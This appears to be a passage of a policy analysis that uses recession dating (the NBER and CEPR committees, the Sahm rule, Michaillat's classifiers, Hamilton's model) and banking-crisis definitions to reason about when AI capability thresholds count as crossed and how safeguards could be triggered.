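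Choosing the month was harder, because the peaks of the monthly series were up to seven months apart. The committee chose December 2007, when both income and payroll employment peaked. Payroll employment had fallen every month since, while income had zigzagged just below its peak until June before falling further. Sales had a well-defined peak in June 2008, but the committee considered them an imperfect measure of production, partly because they covered only goods. Someone who trusted sales more could have defended June 2008 as the date. The committee explained the strengths and faults of each series in its announcement, so critics could identify which judgments they disagreed with.

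By the time the committee announced the recession, a year after it began, the economy had already lost 1.2 million jobs in 2008, according to The Bond Buyer's *It's Official*. The two-quarter rule would have taken even longer. On the figures then available, GDP had not fallen for two consecutive quarters, and the first estimate for the final quarter of 2008 was not due until late January 2009.

### The two-month recession of 2020

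In 2020 the committee took only four months to identify the peak. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) placed it in February, when consumer spending and income clearly peaked. Payroll employment also peaked that month, but the payroll survey counts workers on paid furlough as employed, so the committee also checked the household survey, which does not. Employment in that survey was flat from December to February, then fell steeply in March.

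Nobody knew in June 2020 how long the downturn would last. The committee ruled that the fall was large and widespread enough to be a recession "even if it turns out to be briefer than earlier contractions". In July 2021 it dated the trough to April 2020, which made the recession two months long, the shortest on record in the United States. The previous shortest, in 1980, lasted six months, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021).

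The 2020 recession lasted two months, which is not "more than a few months", so the committee let depth and diffusion outweigh the duration in its own definition. This was sensible, because the economy had lost 22 million jobs, as BNN Bloomberg reported, and a list of recessions without that episode would be of little use. The NBER uses the episode as its example of how the criteria offset one another, but it is too extreme to offer much guidance on milder cases.

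OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement could similarly let greater speed make up for shorter duration. A company that runs at five times the 2024 pace for three months, which meets the lagging indicator on its shorter reading, gains 12 extra months of progress. A company that ran at ten times the 2024 pace for six weeks would gain 13.5 extra months and still not meet the indicator. A rule that counted the extra progress, (*speed* − 1) × *months*, would treat the two cases alike. It would also set in advance how far depth can make up for duration, which the NBER's committee does not do.

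The 2020 peak also has two correct dates. The monthly peak was in February 2020, while the quarterly peak was in the last quarter of 2019. The collapse in March was so sharp that it pulled the whole first quarter below the previous quarter's level.

### Two falling quarters in 2022

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), GDP by Industry, and Corporate Profits (Revised)* (2022) reported that GDP fell at an annual rate of 1.6 percent in the first quarter of 2022 and 0.6 percent in the second. These declines met the two-quarter rule, and some commentators declared a recession, but the committee did not.

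Most other evidence pointed to growth. First Trust, an investment firm, noted that the unemployment rate had dropped, payrolls were growing by 438,000 a month and industrial production was growing at an annual rate of 4.0 percent. Goel, Herzon and Matheny (2022), writing for S&P Global, noted that GDI had risen in both quarters and that the average of GDP and GDI had risen slightly.

The average of GDP and GDI soon stopped supporting the committee's case. By late September, revisions had left GDI growth at 0.8 percent in the first quarter and 0.1 percent in the second, according to First Trust's figures. Averaging these with GDP gives declines of 0.4 percent and about 0.3 percent, so output had fallen for two quarters even by this measure. The case against a recession therefore rested on depth and diffusion, since the declines were tiny and employment and industrial production were rising.

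Two years later, the statisticians revised the second quarter of 2022 to growth of 0.3 percent, as Axios' *About that 2022 "technical recession"* (2024) reported. Frankel (2024), in *BEA revision confirms no recession in 2022*, argued that this vindicated the committee, on which he had once served. The revision shows that the two-quarter rule can falsely signal a recession when it relies on early figures. But the committee's decision did not depend on the revision and would have been reasonable even if GDP growth had stayed negative.

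The rule failed in the opposite direction in 2001. In November, when the published figures showed a fall in GDP in only one quarter, the committee announced that a recession had begun in March. A memo from the NBER (2003, with later additions) records the revisions that followed. In July 2002 a revision showed three consecutive quarters of decline, so the rule would have signalled a recession eight months after the committee did. By July 2008 further revisions had turned the middle quarter positive, and the period no longer counted as a recession under the rule.

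### How long the decisions take

The committee has dated six recessions since 1980. The lags below are in months and come from the NBER.

| Peak | Announced | Lag | Trough | Announced | Lag | Length of recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | July 1981 | 12 | 6 |
| July 1981 | January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 | July 1983 | 8 | 16 |
| July 1990 | April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 | December 1992 | 21 | 8 |
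| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | July 2003 | 20 | 8 |
| December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | September 2010 | 15 | 18 |
| February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | July 2021 | 15 | 2 |

The committee took a little over seven months on average to announce peaks and about fifteen to announce troughs. In three of the six cases, the recession was over or in its last month by the time the committee announced its start. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008) concluded that policymakers who want to soften a recession cannot wait for the official declaration, and that there is often little doubt about a recession well before then. In June 2020, Frankel wrote, the numbers led to the same conclusion as "looking out the window".

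Troughs take longer to date than peaks, partly because the committee must be sure that any new decline would count as a separate recession. When the committee ruled in July 2003 that the trough had come in November 2001, GDP was 3.3 percent above its earlier peak, but employment had not begun to recover. The committee treated GDP as decisive because it was the broadest measure of economic activity.

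The lag in dating peaks is a closer comparison for AI thresholds than the lag in dating troughs, because developers need to know when a capability arrived and rarely have to determine when one disappeared.

### The euro-area committee

The Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists, set up a similar committee for the euro area in 2003. The committee dates recessions by quarter instead of by month because it considers the quarterly data more reliable. Its definition is close to the American one, but adds that a recession is "usually visible in two or more consecutive quarters" of falling GDP, employment and other measures.

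In practice, the Euro Area Business Cycle Dating Committee treats two consecutive quarters of falling GDP as typical of a recession, but neither necessary nor sufficient for one. It dates one recession from early 1980 to the third quarter of 1982, although GDP rose in some of those quarters and was higher at the end than at the start. More recently, it has three times decided not to call a recession after GDP fell for two quarters. It judged the falls of late 2020 and early 2021 to be part of an unsteady recovery, and it dismissed the very small falls around the turn of 2023 and in the second half of that year.

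In *Not every downturn is a recession* (2023), the Euro Area Business Cycle Dating Committee said it would be premature to call the first of the small falls a recession. When trend growth is close to zero, slightly negative quarters occur regularly by chance. Employment was also growing, and unemployment was at a record low of 6.5 percent. The committee left open the possibility that a later, broader decline might date back to the same peak.

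In Europe, diffusion can mean that a downturn spreads across industries, countries or both. The committee originally required a turning point to appear in most euro-area countries. It dropped that condition in October 2012 and now considers only the area as a whole. Under the current approach, the third quarter of 2011 was a peak for the euro area but not for Germany. Anyone defining an AI threshold would face a similar choice, such as whether to require a gain across several tests or only in their average.

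Two of the European committee's practices would be useful for dating AI capability thresholds. Since October 2013 it has published its findings after every meeting, including those at which it dates nothing, because it considers a decision not to date equally informative. In 2022, by contrast, Americans had to infer their committee's view from its silence. A published record of negative findings would help anyone count false alarms. The European committee has also quantified its uncertainty. Bruegel's *Blogs review* reports that the committee gave a 75 percent probability that the third quarter of 2011 would still be a peak of GDP on the data available three years later.

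### Should recessions be about slack instead?

Romer and Romer were both members of the American committee when they wrote their history, but they were speaking for themselves. They defend the idea of a recession with a statistical model that uses only GDP growth since 1947. The model divides quarters into two groups, one in which the economy grows at an average annual rate of 3.9 percent and one in which it shrinks at an average annual rate of 1.6 percent. The shrinking quarters make up 14 percent of the total and closely match the committee's recessions. Recessions therefore seem to be a real feature of the economy and worth dating. It is less clear that AI capabilities have such a break. If they rise smoothly, the date they cross a threshold depends mostly on where someone chose to set it.

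Romer and Romer are more critical of how the dates were set. The NBER based its dates for recessions before the Great Depression largely on written accounts and on indexes measured relative to a trend, which tends to put peaks too early and troughs too late. Its researchers later used changing lists of statistics. When two of them dated the recession of 1973–75, seven of the 19 series they used were not adjusted for inflation. They also used the unemployment rate, which the modern committee leaves out because it tends to lag. In its 2003 memo, the committee called GDP the single best measure of activity, but it now says it gives the most weight to income and payroll employment.

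Their main proposal is to define a recession as a large and rapid rise in economic slack, the shortfall of activity from its normal level. Activity can fall because slack rises or because the normal level declines. In the United States the normal level has grown steadily, so activity has fallen only when slack rose quickly, and defining recessions by falling activity or by rising slack gives nearly the same list. In slow-growing economies the two definitions give different results. Japan had four episodes between 2012 and 2018 that might count as recessions based on falling GDP. Unemployment did not rise in any of them, and at most one would be a serious candidate based on slack.

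The new definition could also change the American record. It might remove the recession of 1945. Employment fell by 7.3 percent within a year at the end of the Second World War, and GDP fell by 12.3 percent between 1945 and 1946, but unemployment rose only from 1.1 percent to 4.0 percent, partly because many women left the labour force. The recession of 2007–09 might begin a little later. A model based on slack gives only a 21 percent probability that the first quarter of 2008 was part of that recession and 43 percent for the second quarter, although other data support including that quarter.

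The main argument for the present practice is continuity. The 2003 memo conceded that a definition based on unused resources would be "defensible", but said it would make new dates inconsistent with old ones. Under that definition, the recession might still have been going on in late 2003, because employers had cut almost a million jobs since November 2001 and unemployment had risen from 5.6 to 6.4 percent.

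Slack is also harder to measure, because nobody observes an economy's normal level of output. Romer and Romer used estimates from the Congressional Budget Office, so any dispute about those estimates would become a dispute about the dates. The European committee already reasons partly in terms of slack, but for that reason it relies on the labour market instead of potential output. This seems a good compromise for slow-growing economies. For the United States, the gain from using slack seems too small to justify breaking the continuity of the series.

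Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are more like the slack definition of a recession than the current one, because they compare the pace of progress with a normal pace. When AI is already doing some of the research, nobody can observe what the pace would have been without it. A threshold based on the level of a capability avoids that problem, just as the NBER's committee avoids it by looking for an actual fall in activity.

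Romer and Romer also want the committee to be more precise, whichever definition it uses. They suggest approximate figures for words such as "significant" and approximate weights for the main series. The committee would still use judgment for unusual events such as extreme weather or a terrorist attack. This would suit AI thresholds well. A developer could publish provisional weights for its tests before a model is ready and give a written reason whenever it departs from them, as the committee did for furloughed workers in 2020.

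## Can a fixed rule call a recession sooner?

A trigger rule is a fixed formula that signals an event in real time from published data. Economists have built such rules for recessions because the NBER's committee takes a little over seven months on average to announce a peak. The best-known rule usually signals a recession within about three months of its start, but it falsely signaled one in 2024.

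### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, published her rule in 2019. She wanted it to trigger relief such as stimulus cheques automatically in a recession, "taking the politics out of it", as she writes in her newsletter. An if-then commitment similarly ties a response to a trigger.

Let *u*(*t*) be the unemployment rate in month *t*. The rule first averages three months, then compares that average with its own lowest value in the previous 12 months:

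*a*(*t*) = [*u*(*t*) + *u*(*t* − 1) + *u*(*t* − 2)] / 3

*S*(*t*) = *a*(*t*) − min[*a*(*t* − 1), …, *a*(*t* − 12)]

The rule signals a recession when *S*(*t*) reaches 0.50 percentage points. Averaging reduces the noise in the monthly survey, and measuring from a recent low lets the rule work whether unemployment is normally 4 percent or 8 percent.

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in May 2024 and 4.1 percent in June, as Ma (2024) reported. It rose to 4.3 percent in July, according to Fortune (2024). DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained* gives the lowest three-month average of the previous year as 3.60 percent. The July reading was therefore

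(4.0 + 4.1 + 4.3) / 3 − 3.60 = 4.13 − 3.60 = 0.53.

This agrees with FRED's official series, *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator (SAHMREALTIME)*, which had risen from 0.30 in March to 0.43 in June. If July's rate had stayed at 4.1 percent, the reading would have been 0.47 and the rule would have given no signal.

Small differences in the rule's wording also change the result. Fox Business' *The July jobs report just triggered a reliable recession indicator* compared the three-month average with the lowest single month, 3.5 percent, and got 0.63. This and the correct figure were both above the cut-off, but in June the same mistake would have turned a reading below the cut-off into a signal.

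Sahm doubted her own rule, telling Fortune that "this time really could be different" because immigration and people's movements in and out of the labour force were also affecting the unemployment rate. Three days later she said the economy was not yet in recession but was "uncomfortably close", Fortune reported. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) found mixed support for her explanation. People entering or re-entering the labour force accounted for only about a third of the past year's rise in unemployment, and people who had lost jobs for almost two-thirds. But layoffs remained below their pre-pandemic level, employment was still growing, and GDP had grown at an annual rate of 2.8 percent in the second quarter.

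More than two years later, the NBER has not declared a recession for 2024. If Congress had tied stimulus payments to the Sahm rule, the government would have sent them during an expansion. Sahm reached the right answer by looking at evidence that the rule leaves out, as the committee does.

### How good is its record?

Pascal Michaillat, an economist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, has compared many rules of this kind. *Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier* (Michaillat, 2025) puts the Sahm rule's average delay at 2.7 months and its longest at seven. *Has the Recession Started?* (Michaillat and Saez, 2024) finds that the rule worked perfectly from 1960 to 2022, but Michaillat reports that it fails before 1960.

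The Congressional Research Service gives a different record, in which the rule signaled all nine recessions since 1960 by their fourth month and also gave a false alarm in November 1976. Such discrepancies can arise when one researcher uses unemployment figures as first published and another uses revised ones, so a trigger rule should specify the data vintage as well as the formula.

The cut-off of 0.50 separates past American recessions from other periods, but no theory implies it, and there have been few recessions to fit it to. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) found that the same cut-off identifies only four of Japan's 11 recessions.

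The OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) summarises a study that chose a separate cut-off for each of 32 countries. The best cut-off for Japan was 0.1. With these cut-offs, the rule caught roughly two-thirds of recessions early. Of its 154 alerts, 37 percent were false, even though the study counted an alert as correct if a recession occurred within 12 months before or after it. A cut-off that works in one country is a poor guide to the right one for another, and the same caution applies to using one AI company's cut-off for a rival's models.

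### Finding the month with Bry and Boschan's algorithm

The Sahm rule signals that a recession has probably begun, but it does not identify the month of the peak. In 1971 Gerhard Bry and Charlotte Boschan published a computer procedure for that task through the NBER. It turns the methods that Burns and Mitchell applied by eye into steps that a program can carry out on one monthly series:

1. Replace extreme values, such as a month disrupted by a strike, with smoothed ones.
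2. Take a 12-month moving average. Mark a month as a possible peak if it is higher than the five months on either side, and as a possible trough if it is lower.
3. Make peaks and troughs alternate by keeping the highest of several successive peaks and the lowest of several successive troughs.
4. Search within five months of each turn on a less heavily smoothed curve, and remove cycles shorter than 15 months.
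5. Search again near the remaining turns on a moving average of only three to six months.
6. Find the corresponding high or low in the original series.
7. Discard turns within six months of either end of the data, full cycles shorter than 15 months, and phases shorter than five months. A phase is a single rise or fall.

The algorithm starts with heavy smoothing to separate lasting swings from noise. But smoothing also makes the date less precise, so later steps gradually return to the original figures.

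Don Harding and Adrian Pagan published a simpler quarterly version in 2002. A quarter is a peak if output is higher than in the two quarters before and the two quarters after. Phases must last at least two quarters, and full cycles at least five.

These are tools for retrospective dating. Under the six-month restriction in the last step, a researcher could not accept December 2007 as a peak until figures for mid-2008 existed. The standard algorithm also sets a minimum length for a phase, with no exception for very deep falls, so it would discard the two-month collapse in payroll employment in early 2020 as too short.

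The rule also doesn't specify how to combine several series. Applying it to each of the main American indicators in 2008 would have given different months for the peak, and someone would still have had to choose weights or a voting rule to settle on one.

### Hamilton's hidden states

In 1989, James Hamilton proposed a model that gives a probability of recession instead of a yes or no. It assumes the economy is always in one of two states, expansion or recession, which nobody can observe directly. Output tends to grow in expansions and shrink in recessions, but growth varies enough that a single weak quarter could occur in either. Romer and Romer used a model of this family in their test, described earlier, of whether recessions are a real feature of the economy.

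Using American output from the early 1950s to 1984, Hamilton estimated that growth averaged about 1.16 percent a quarter in expansions and −0.36 percent in recessions, with a standard deviation of 0.77 points around each average. He also estimated the transition probabilities between the two states. An economy in recession had a 75.5 percent chance of staying in recession the next quarter, and an economy in expansion had a 9.5 percent chance of entering recession. The average recession therefore lasted 1 / (1 − 0.755) quarters, or about four.

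Suppose that *P* is last quarter's probability of recession. Before the new growth figure arrives, the model carries the probability forward:

*prior* = 0.755*P* + 0.095(1 − *P*).

It then applies Bayes' rule. If *R* is the likelihood of the new growth figure in a recession and *E* is its likelihood in an expansion, the updated probability is

*prior* × *R* / [*prior* × *R* + (1 − *prior*) × *E*].

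Start with a 5 percent probability of recession. The transition probabilities raise it to 12.8 percent before any new data. If output then falls by 0.5 percent, that figure is about ten times as likely in a recession as in an expansion, and the probability jumps to 60 percent. Another quarter like it brings the probability to 91 percent, while growth of 1 percent would instead cut it to 17 percent. (This example leaves out the original model's adjustment for the growth of the previous four quarters.)

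Later data can also change the probability for an earlier quarter, so the same model can detect a recession in real time and date it afterwards. The user has to choose how high the probability must be before calling a recession. A high cut-off avoids many false alarms but can delay the call. Michaillat reports that such models did not detect the recession that followed the December 2007 peak until January 2009, a month after the committee announced it. Weak but positive GDP growth in early 2008 probably contributed to the delay.

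### Adding a second indicator

Adding evidence with different errors can make a signal faster without causing more false alarms. According to the Philadelphia Fed, Minchul Shin and Rahul Billakanti do this by converting each of many economic series into an on-or-off "at-risk" signal, based on whether it has crossed its own threshold, and then combining the signals.

Michaillat and Saez use only unemployment and job vacancies. Unemployment rises in a typical recession while vacancies fall. They measure each change from its extreme over the past year and take the smaller one:

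*indicator* = min(rise in unemployment, fall in vacancies).

A brief rise in unemployment triggers this rule only if vacancies have also fallen. Because the combined indicator is less noisy, Michaillat and Saez can use a lower cut-off than the Sahm rule. A recession may have started when the indicator reaches 0.3 percentage points, and the rule treats it as certain at 0.8 points. Michaillat finds that the rule detects recessions an average of 1.2 months after they start, compared with 2.7 months for the Sahm rule.

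Michaillat then asked whether other ways of processing the two series would do better. His 2025 program varied how to smooth the data (22 options), how far back to look for the extreme (13), whether to measure changes in points or percentages (11), and how to combine the two series (22). Together, these options produce 69,212 indicators. He tried 10,000 cut-offs on each, for nearly 700 million possible rules, which he calls classifiers.

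The NBER dates 15 recessions between April 1929 and December 2021, and the program kept only classifiers that gave exactly 15 signals in that period. Michaillat's label for the 2,343,752 classifiers that passed, "perfect", is too generous because they could still give their signals at the wrong times. One gave them 273 months early on average.

Michaillat then measured each classifier's timing errors by subtracting the official start of each recession from the signal date, and calculated their average and standard deviation. He found 210 classifiers that no other classifier could beat on both measures, and he calls this group the anticipation-precision frontier. From these, he kept the seven whose errors had a standard deviation below three months.

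After a signal, the program converts the classifier's past timing errors into a probability. If *k* is the number of months since the signal, *μ* the average delay and *σ* the standard deviation, the probability that the recession has begun is

Φ[(*k* + *μ*) / *σ*],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier with an average delay of 2.1 months and a standard deviation of 1.8 gives 88 percent as soon as it signals and 99 percent two months later.

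The formula allows for uncertainty about when a recession began but not about whether one did, because it assumes that a classifier with no past false alarms will never give a false alarm. Averaging the seven classifiers gave a 71 percent probability of recession for May 2025 because five of them had signalled. That figure measures agreement among similar rules using the same two data series, rather than the probability that they are right.

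### Why the estimates ranged from 25 to 83 percent

A backtest checks a rule on events its designer did not use to build it. Michaillat trained his program on data up to a chosen year, then ran the selected classifiers on later recessions. The last column below comes from multiplying each probability by the number of classifiers.

| Training period | Classifiers selected | Recessions in the later test | Average delay in the test | Recession probability, May 2025 | Classifiers signalling |
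|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–1964 | 8 | 8 | 3.9 months | 25% | 2 |
| 1929–1984 | 6 | 4 | 1.2 months | 83% | 5 |
| 1929–2004 | 12 | 2 | 2.7 months | 58% | 7 |
| 1929–2021 | 7 | None | None | 71% | 5 |

Every classifier in the three backtests detected all the later recessions up to 2021 without a false alarm, so their records gave no reason to trust the 25 percent estimate over the 83 percent one. The program chose different formulas depending on the training period. Some classifiers trained to 1984 used unemployment alone, while some trained to 1964 required unemployment and vacancies to move together. These formulas gave the same results for past recessions but different results for a long, mild slowdown unlike the cases in the record. Each set had so few classifiers that a handful could account for the whole gap between the estimates.

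The method was unreliable when trained on a shorter history. When Michaillat used only data up to 1955, which covered five recessions, it selected 15 classifiers with perfect records up to then. Thirteen of them missed at least one later recession, and some missed as many as seven.

Michaillat also tried to rule out overfitting, which means fitting a method to accidents of past data. He checked whether the classifiers could match the dates on which 15 American first ladies have died since 1929, but the standard deviation of the timing errors exceeded 500 months. This shows that two economic series cannot be made to fit just any list of dates, but not that the classifiers can tell a recession from a slowdown, which was the harder test in 2023 and 2024.

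Michaillat (2025), in *Recession Detection Along the Anticipation-Precision Frontier*, called the labour market's signal "unambiguous" and wrote that the conditions of a recession were already present. If he was wrong, he wrote, he would retrain the program, remove the classifiers that had given a false alarm, and conclude that detecting recessions from labour-market data was harder than he had thought.

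### The false alarm and the retraining

In October 2026 Michaillat did much of that in a revised version of the paper, *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*. The program now starts with 95,832 indicators and gives each classifier two cut-offs, a lower one for an early warning and a higher one for a final warning. It also compares 34 ways of choosing among the classifiers, such as picking those that give the earliest first warnings or reach certainty soonest.

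To imitate a user who cannot see the future, the program starts each test period by using only earlier data to pick the selection method with the best average score in earlier tests. It then runs the classifier chosen by that method through the test period. A recession month adds one "probability-month" to the classifier's error score if the classifier gives a zero probability of recession, and 0.4 if it gives 60 percent. The scoring is reversed for the 2023–24 slowdown, so a month at 60 percent adds 0.6.

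In this simulation the program detected all six recessions since 1980. On average, its early warnings came 1.2 months after a recession began and its final warnings came after 4.8 months, compared with 6.3 months for the committee's announcements. The simulated probability of recession reached 100 percent in August 2008, the same month the economist Edward Leamer circulated a paper arguing that there was no chance the economy was in recession. But the program's final warning for the 1981–82 recession came five months after the committee's announcement.

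The program would also have declared a recession with full certainty in July 2024. Michaillat concludes that the usual way to design such rules, choosing classifiers for their early warnings in past data, works badly on new data. The seven methods that chose classifiers this way ranked last among the 34. The fastest accumulated 23 probability-months of error during the slowdown, compared with seven for the method that performed best overall.

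When Michaillat added the slowdown to the training data as a period without a recession, 1,028 of the 1,521 perfect classifiers remained. The slowdown eliminated more of them than any recession since the early 1980s. The current classifier gives a recession probability of zero for all of 2023 and 2024, but this is not evidence of skill, because the program selected it using data from those years. It also gives zero for January to August 2026, which will be a fairer test.

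The simulation has a similar limit. The program has no access to later data in each test, but Michaillat knew how all the episodes had turned out when he designed it and chose the 34 methods. The simulation is still much better evidence than a perfect fit to past data.

### The price of speed

The table compares the committee with several rules. Each lag starts in the first month after the peak. The periods differ somewhat, so small gaps between lags mean little.

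| Method | Average lag | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBER committee | 6.3 months | None by definition | None by definition |
| Sahm rule, United States since 1960 | 2.7 months | 2024, and 1976 by one count | None |
| Michaillat and Saez's rule | 1.2 months | 2023–24 | None |
| Michaillat's retrained program, early warning | 1.2 months | 2023–24 | None of six |
| Michaillat's retrained program, final warning | 4.8 months | 2024 | None of six |
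| Program as trained in 1978, final warning | 7.8 months | None | None of six |
| Sahm rule with national cut-offs, 32 countries | Varies | 37% of alerts | About a third not caught early |

The program trained in 1978 and never retrained shows the tradeoff between speed and avoiding false warnings most clearly. It put the probability of recession during the 2023–24 slowdown at no more than 42 percent, so it never issued a false final warning. But its probabilities took so long to reach certainty that its final warnings came later on average than the committee's announcements.

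Better data can make a rule both faster and more accurate, as vacancy data did. Once a rule makes full use of its data, an earlier signal usually means more false alarms. The right balance depends on what the user will do with the signal. A government that can send relief within days can wait for a clearer signal than one that needs months to prepare.

### A checkable signal can still be wrong

Anyone can redo the calculation and confirm that the Sahm indicator stood at 0.53 in July 2024, and so that the rule gave a signal. That signal doesn't establish that the economy was in recession, because the rule relies on a past link between unemployment and recessions that can weaken when the causes of unemployment change. Redoing the calculation doesn't test whether the link still holds.

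Using several rules helps less than it seems to, because they can all fail for the same reason. Shortly before the Sahm rule signaled a recession, Axios' *America's recession indicators are more busted than ever* (2024) reported that many other indicators had already signaled one, but no major downturn had occurred. It suggested that the pandemic's disruptions to supply and demand were the likely cause. Yield-curve rules, which compare interest rates on short and long loans, also gave false alarms during the slowdown.

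Researchers measure such errors against the committee's dates because the committee considers more evidence, waits for fuller data and has a long, widely accepted record. Hamilton's model gives some independent support for this choice, because it estimates its two states without using the NBER's dates, yet the recession dates it produces are close to them.

The practice also means that a rule can beat the committee only on speed, because any disagreement between them counts as the rule's mistake. Michaillat had to treat the committee's silence about 2023–24 as a finding that no recession had occurred. He notes that he could train his program on any other list of recessions, including one based on Romer and Romer's definition. With a different list, some false alarms might count as correct signals, and vice versa.

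### When a correct date comes too late

Dating a recession a year late does little harm if policymakers act on other evidence in the meantime. If a dangerous AI capability goes undetected for that long, the harm could be permanent, because nobody can recall published or stolen weights. A date that arrives a year late therefore cannot be used to trigger safeguards, even if it is accurate.

The research group Employ America argues that if a rule is designed to avoid all false alarms, a recession is still possible when the rule gives no signal. Such rules can help a government respond to a recession, but they are much less useful for preventing one. Safeguards for AI are mostly preventive, so a trigger rule for them has to tolerate some false alarms.

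Using two cut-offs, as Michaillat and Saez's rule does, would make false alarms less harmful. A developer could tighten security and restrict access at the lower cut-off, and halt development only at the higher one. OpenAI's early controls on Astra followed a similar pattern. A false alarm at the lower cut-off would waste some time and money, but the developer could lift the restrictions afterwards.

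Choosing the cut-offs is harder for AI than for recessions. Five past recessions were too few for Michaillat's program to find reliable rules, and AI developers have no agreed list of past crossings, so they cannot tune a rule on history and then cite a backtest as support. For now they would have to justify each cut-off by how harmful a false alarm would be compared with a miss, publish it before testing the model, and record every signal so that others can later judge which ones were right.

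## When do bank failures count as a systemic crisis?

Banking crises have no equivalent of the NBER's committee, so researchers keep rival lists of them. Luc Laeven of the European Central Bank and Fabian Valencia of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) maintain one of the most widely used. Their rule sets numerical cut-offs for several indicators and counts how many a country has met. Most of the indicators describe the government's response to the crisis. AI thresholds can also end up being dated by the response to them. For Claude Opus 4, the only firm date is when Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards.

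### Three measures out of six

*Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) sets two conditions for a systemic crisis. The banking system must show significant distress, such as runs, losses or liquidations, and the government must respond to significant losses with significant intervention. The crisis becomes systemic in the first year that meets both.

Intervention is significant if the government uses at least three of the six measures below. The last two columns apply the cut-offs to the bank failures of 2023.

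| Measure | Cut-off | US regional banks | Credit Suisse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit freeze or bank holiday | Any | No | No |
| Nationalisation | The state takes over systemically important banks, or a majority stake in them | No | No |
| Restructuring costs | 3 percent of GDP | None | None |
| Liquidity support (emergency lending to banks) | 5 percent of deposits and liabilities to non-residents, and more than double the earlier level | About 1 percent | 4.5 percent |
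| Guarantees on bank liabilities | Full protection, or cover that extends beyond deposits | For individual banks only | For the takeover only |
| Asset purchases | 5 percent of GDP | None reported | None reported |

Severe losses are enough on their own, in any of three forms:

- Nonperforming loans, which borrowers have stopped repaying on time, exceed 20 percent of all loans, after at least doubling in three years.
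- Banks holding at least 20 percent of the system's assets close.
- Restructuring costs exceed 5 percent of GDP.

These conditions cover crises in which the government does little. *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2013) gives the example of Latvia in 1995, where banks with 40 percent of the financial system's assets closed and depositors lost money.

The database contains 164 crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. Laeven and Valencia acknowledge that the cut-offs rest on judgment. They required three measures partly because several governments had recently offered both liquidity support and guarantees as a precaution, and a requirement of two would have counted those cases as crises. They therefore chose the number with known cases in mind, much as Sahm chose a cut-off that fitted past recessions.

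The 2026 update added 13 episodes, three of them borderline. To find candidates, Laeven and Valencia searched IMF reports for about 250 words and phrases associated with banking trouble, then checked the results by hand. Most of the ten new full crises seem to qualify because of the size of their losses. Nonperforming loans peaked above 20 percent in eight of the ten, and restructuring cost Azerbaijan 31 percent of GDP.

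The tenth is Lebanon, where a crisis began in 2019. The tables show nonperforming loans of 15 percent, along with a deposit freeze and a bank holiday, which together count as one measure. They give no figure for restructuring costs. These entries satisfy neither rule. But IMF staff estimated the financial system's losses at about $70 billion, more than three times the country's annual output, so Lebanon clearly belongs on a list of banking crises. Even with numerical cut-offs, someone has to decide how to classify a crisis when figures are missing.

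### The failures of March 2023

On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, nearly a quarter of its deposits. Signature Bank lost about a fifth of its deposits over the next two days. Both banks failed, and First Republic failed on 1 May. The Federal Reserve created a new lending facility on favourable terms, and the authorities protected uninsured depositors at the first two banks. The three banks held 2 percent of American deposits, and liquidity support peaked at about 1 percent of bank liabilities, so the episode fell far short of the definition of a systemic crisis.

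Credit Suisse was a much larger part of its banking system, with 14.2 percent of Swiss banking assets. The Swiss National Bank provided 168 billion francs of emergency liquidity, about a fifth of Swiss GDP, and rival UBS then took over the bank with a state guarantee worth 9 billion francs. Laeven and Valencia exclude the case because liquidity support came to 4.5 percent of the banking system's liabilities, below their 5 percent cut-off, and restructuring cost the state nothing.

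The figure of 4.5 percent may be on the wrong side of the line. It is a share of total liabilities, whereas the definition divides by deposits and liabilities to non-residents, which should be a smaller amount. If those made up less than 90 percent of the total, the ratio would exceed 5 percent:

4.5 / 0.90 = 5.0.

Crossing that line would still not have made the episode a systemic crisis, because Switzerland would have had only one measure, and three are required. Credit Suisse also fell short of the 20 percent of banking assets that would have been enough without intervention. In the same database, liquidity support peaked at only 4.7 percent in the American crisis that began in 2007 and at 3.4 percent in the British one. Both countries qualify easily because they guaranteed liabilities, nationalised banks, bought assets and spent heavily on restructuring.

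Requiring several measures makes each cut-off less decisive. Laeven and Valencia tested this in their 2013 edition on the crises of 2007–11. Germany never reached the cut-off for restructuring costs, but it had taken enough other measures for its crisis to count as systemic. The cut-off mattered more for Spain, whose restructuring costs passed the required 3 percent of GDP in 2011. A cut-off of 1 percent would have made its crisis systemic in 2009. They found few such changes when they moved one cut-off at a time, but they expected more if all the cut-offs fell together.

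Changing the number of required measures had a larger effect. Their table lists 17 systemic crises in that period, and requiring two measures instead of three would have added eight. If an AI threshold combined several tests, a company and its critics would likewise have more reason to dispute how many tests a model must pass than its score on any one of them.

### Keeping a record of near misses

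Laeven and Valencia listed those eight episodes as borderline. The 2026 edition now treats Portugal, Slovenia and Italy as full crises, after restructuring costs reached 11.1 percent of GDP in Portugal and 9.9 percent in Slovenia, while Kazakhstan's 2008 crisis has moved down to borderline. If the first list had contained only clear cases, readers would not have known which omissions were uncertain.

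The borderline category has no clear boundary. In 2013 it covered countries that had taken two measures. Laeven and Valencia now say it covers cases where some indicators approach or cross the cut-offs. Credit Suisse, at 4.5 percent against a cut-off of 5 percent, appears to fit that description, yet Switzerland has no entry for 2023. Vietnam has one for 2022, although the tables show none of the six measures there and nonperforming loans of only 5.85 percent. The main intervention Laeven and Valencia mention is the central bank placing one lender under special control without taking ownership.

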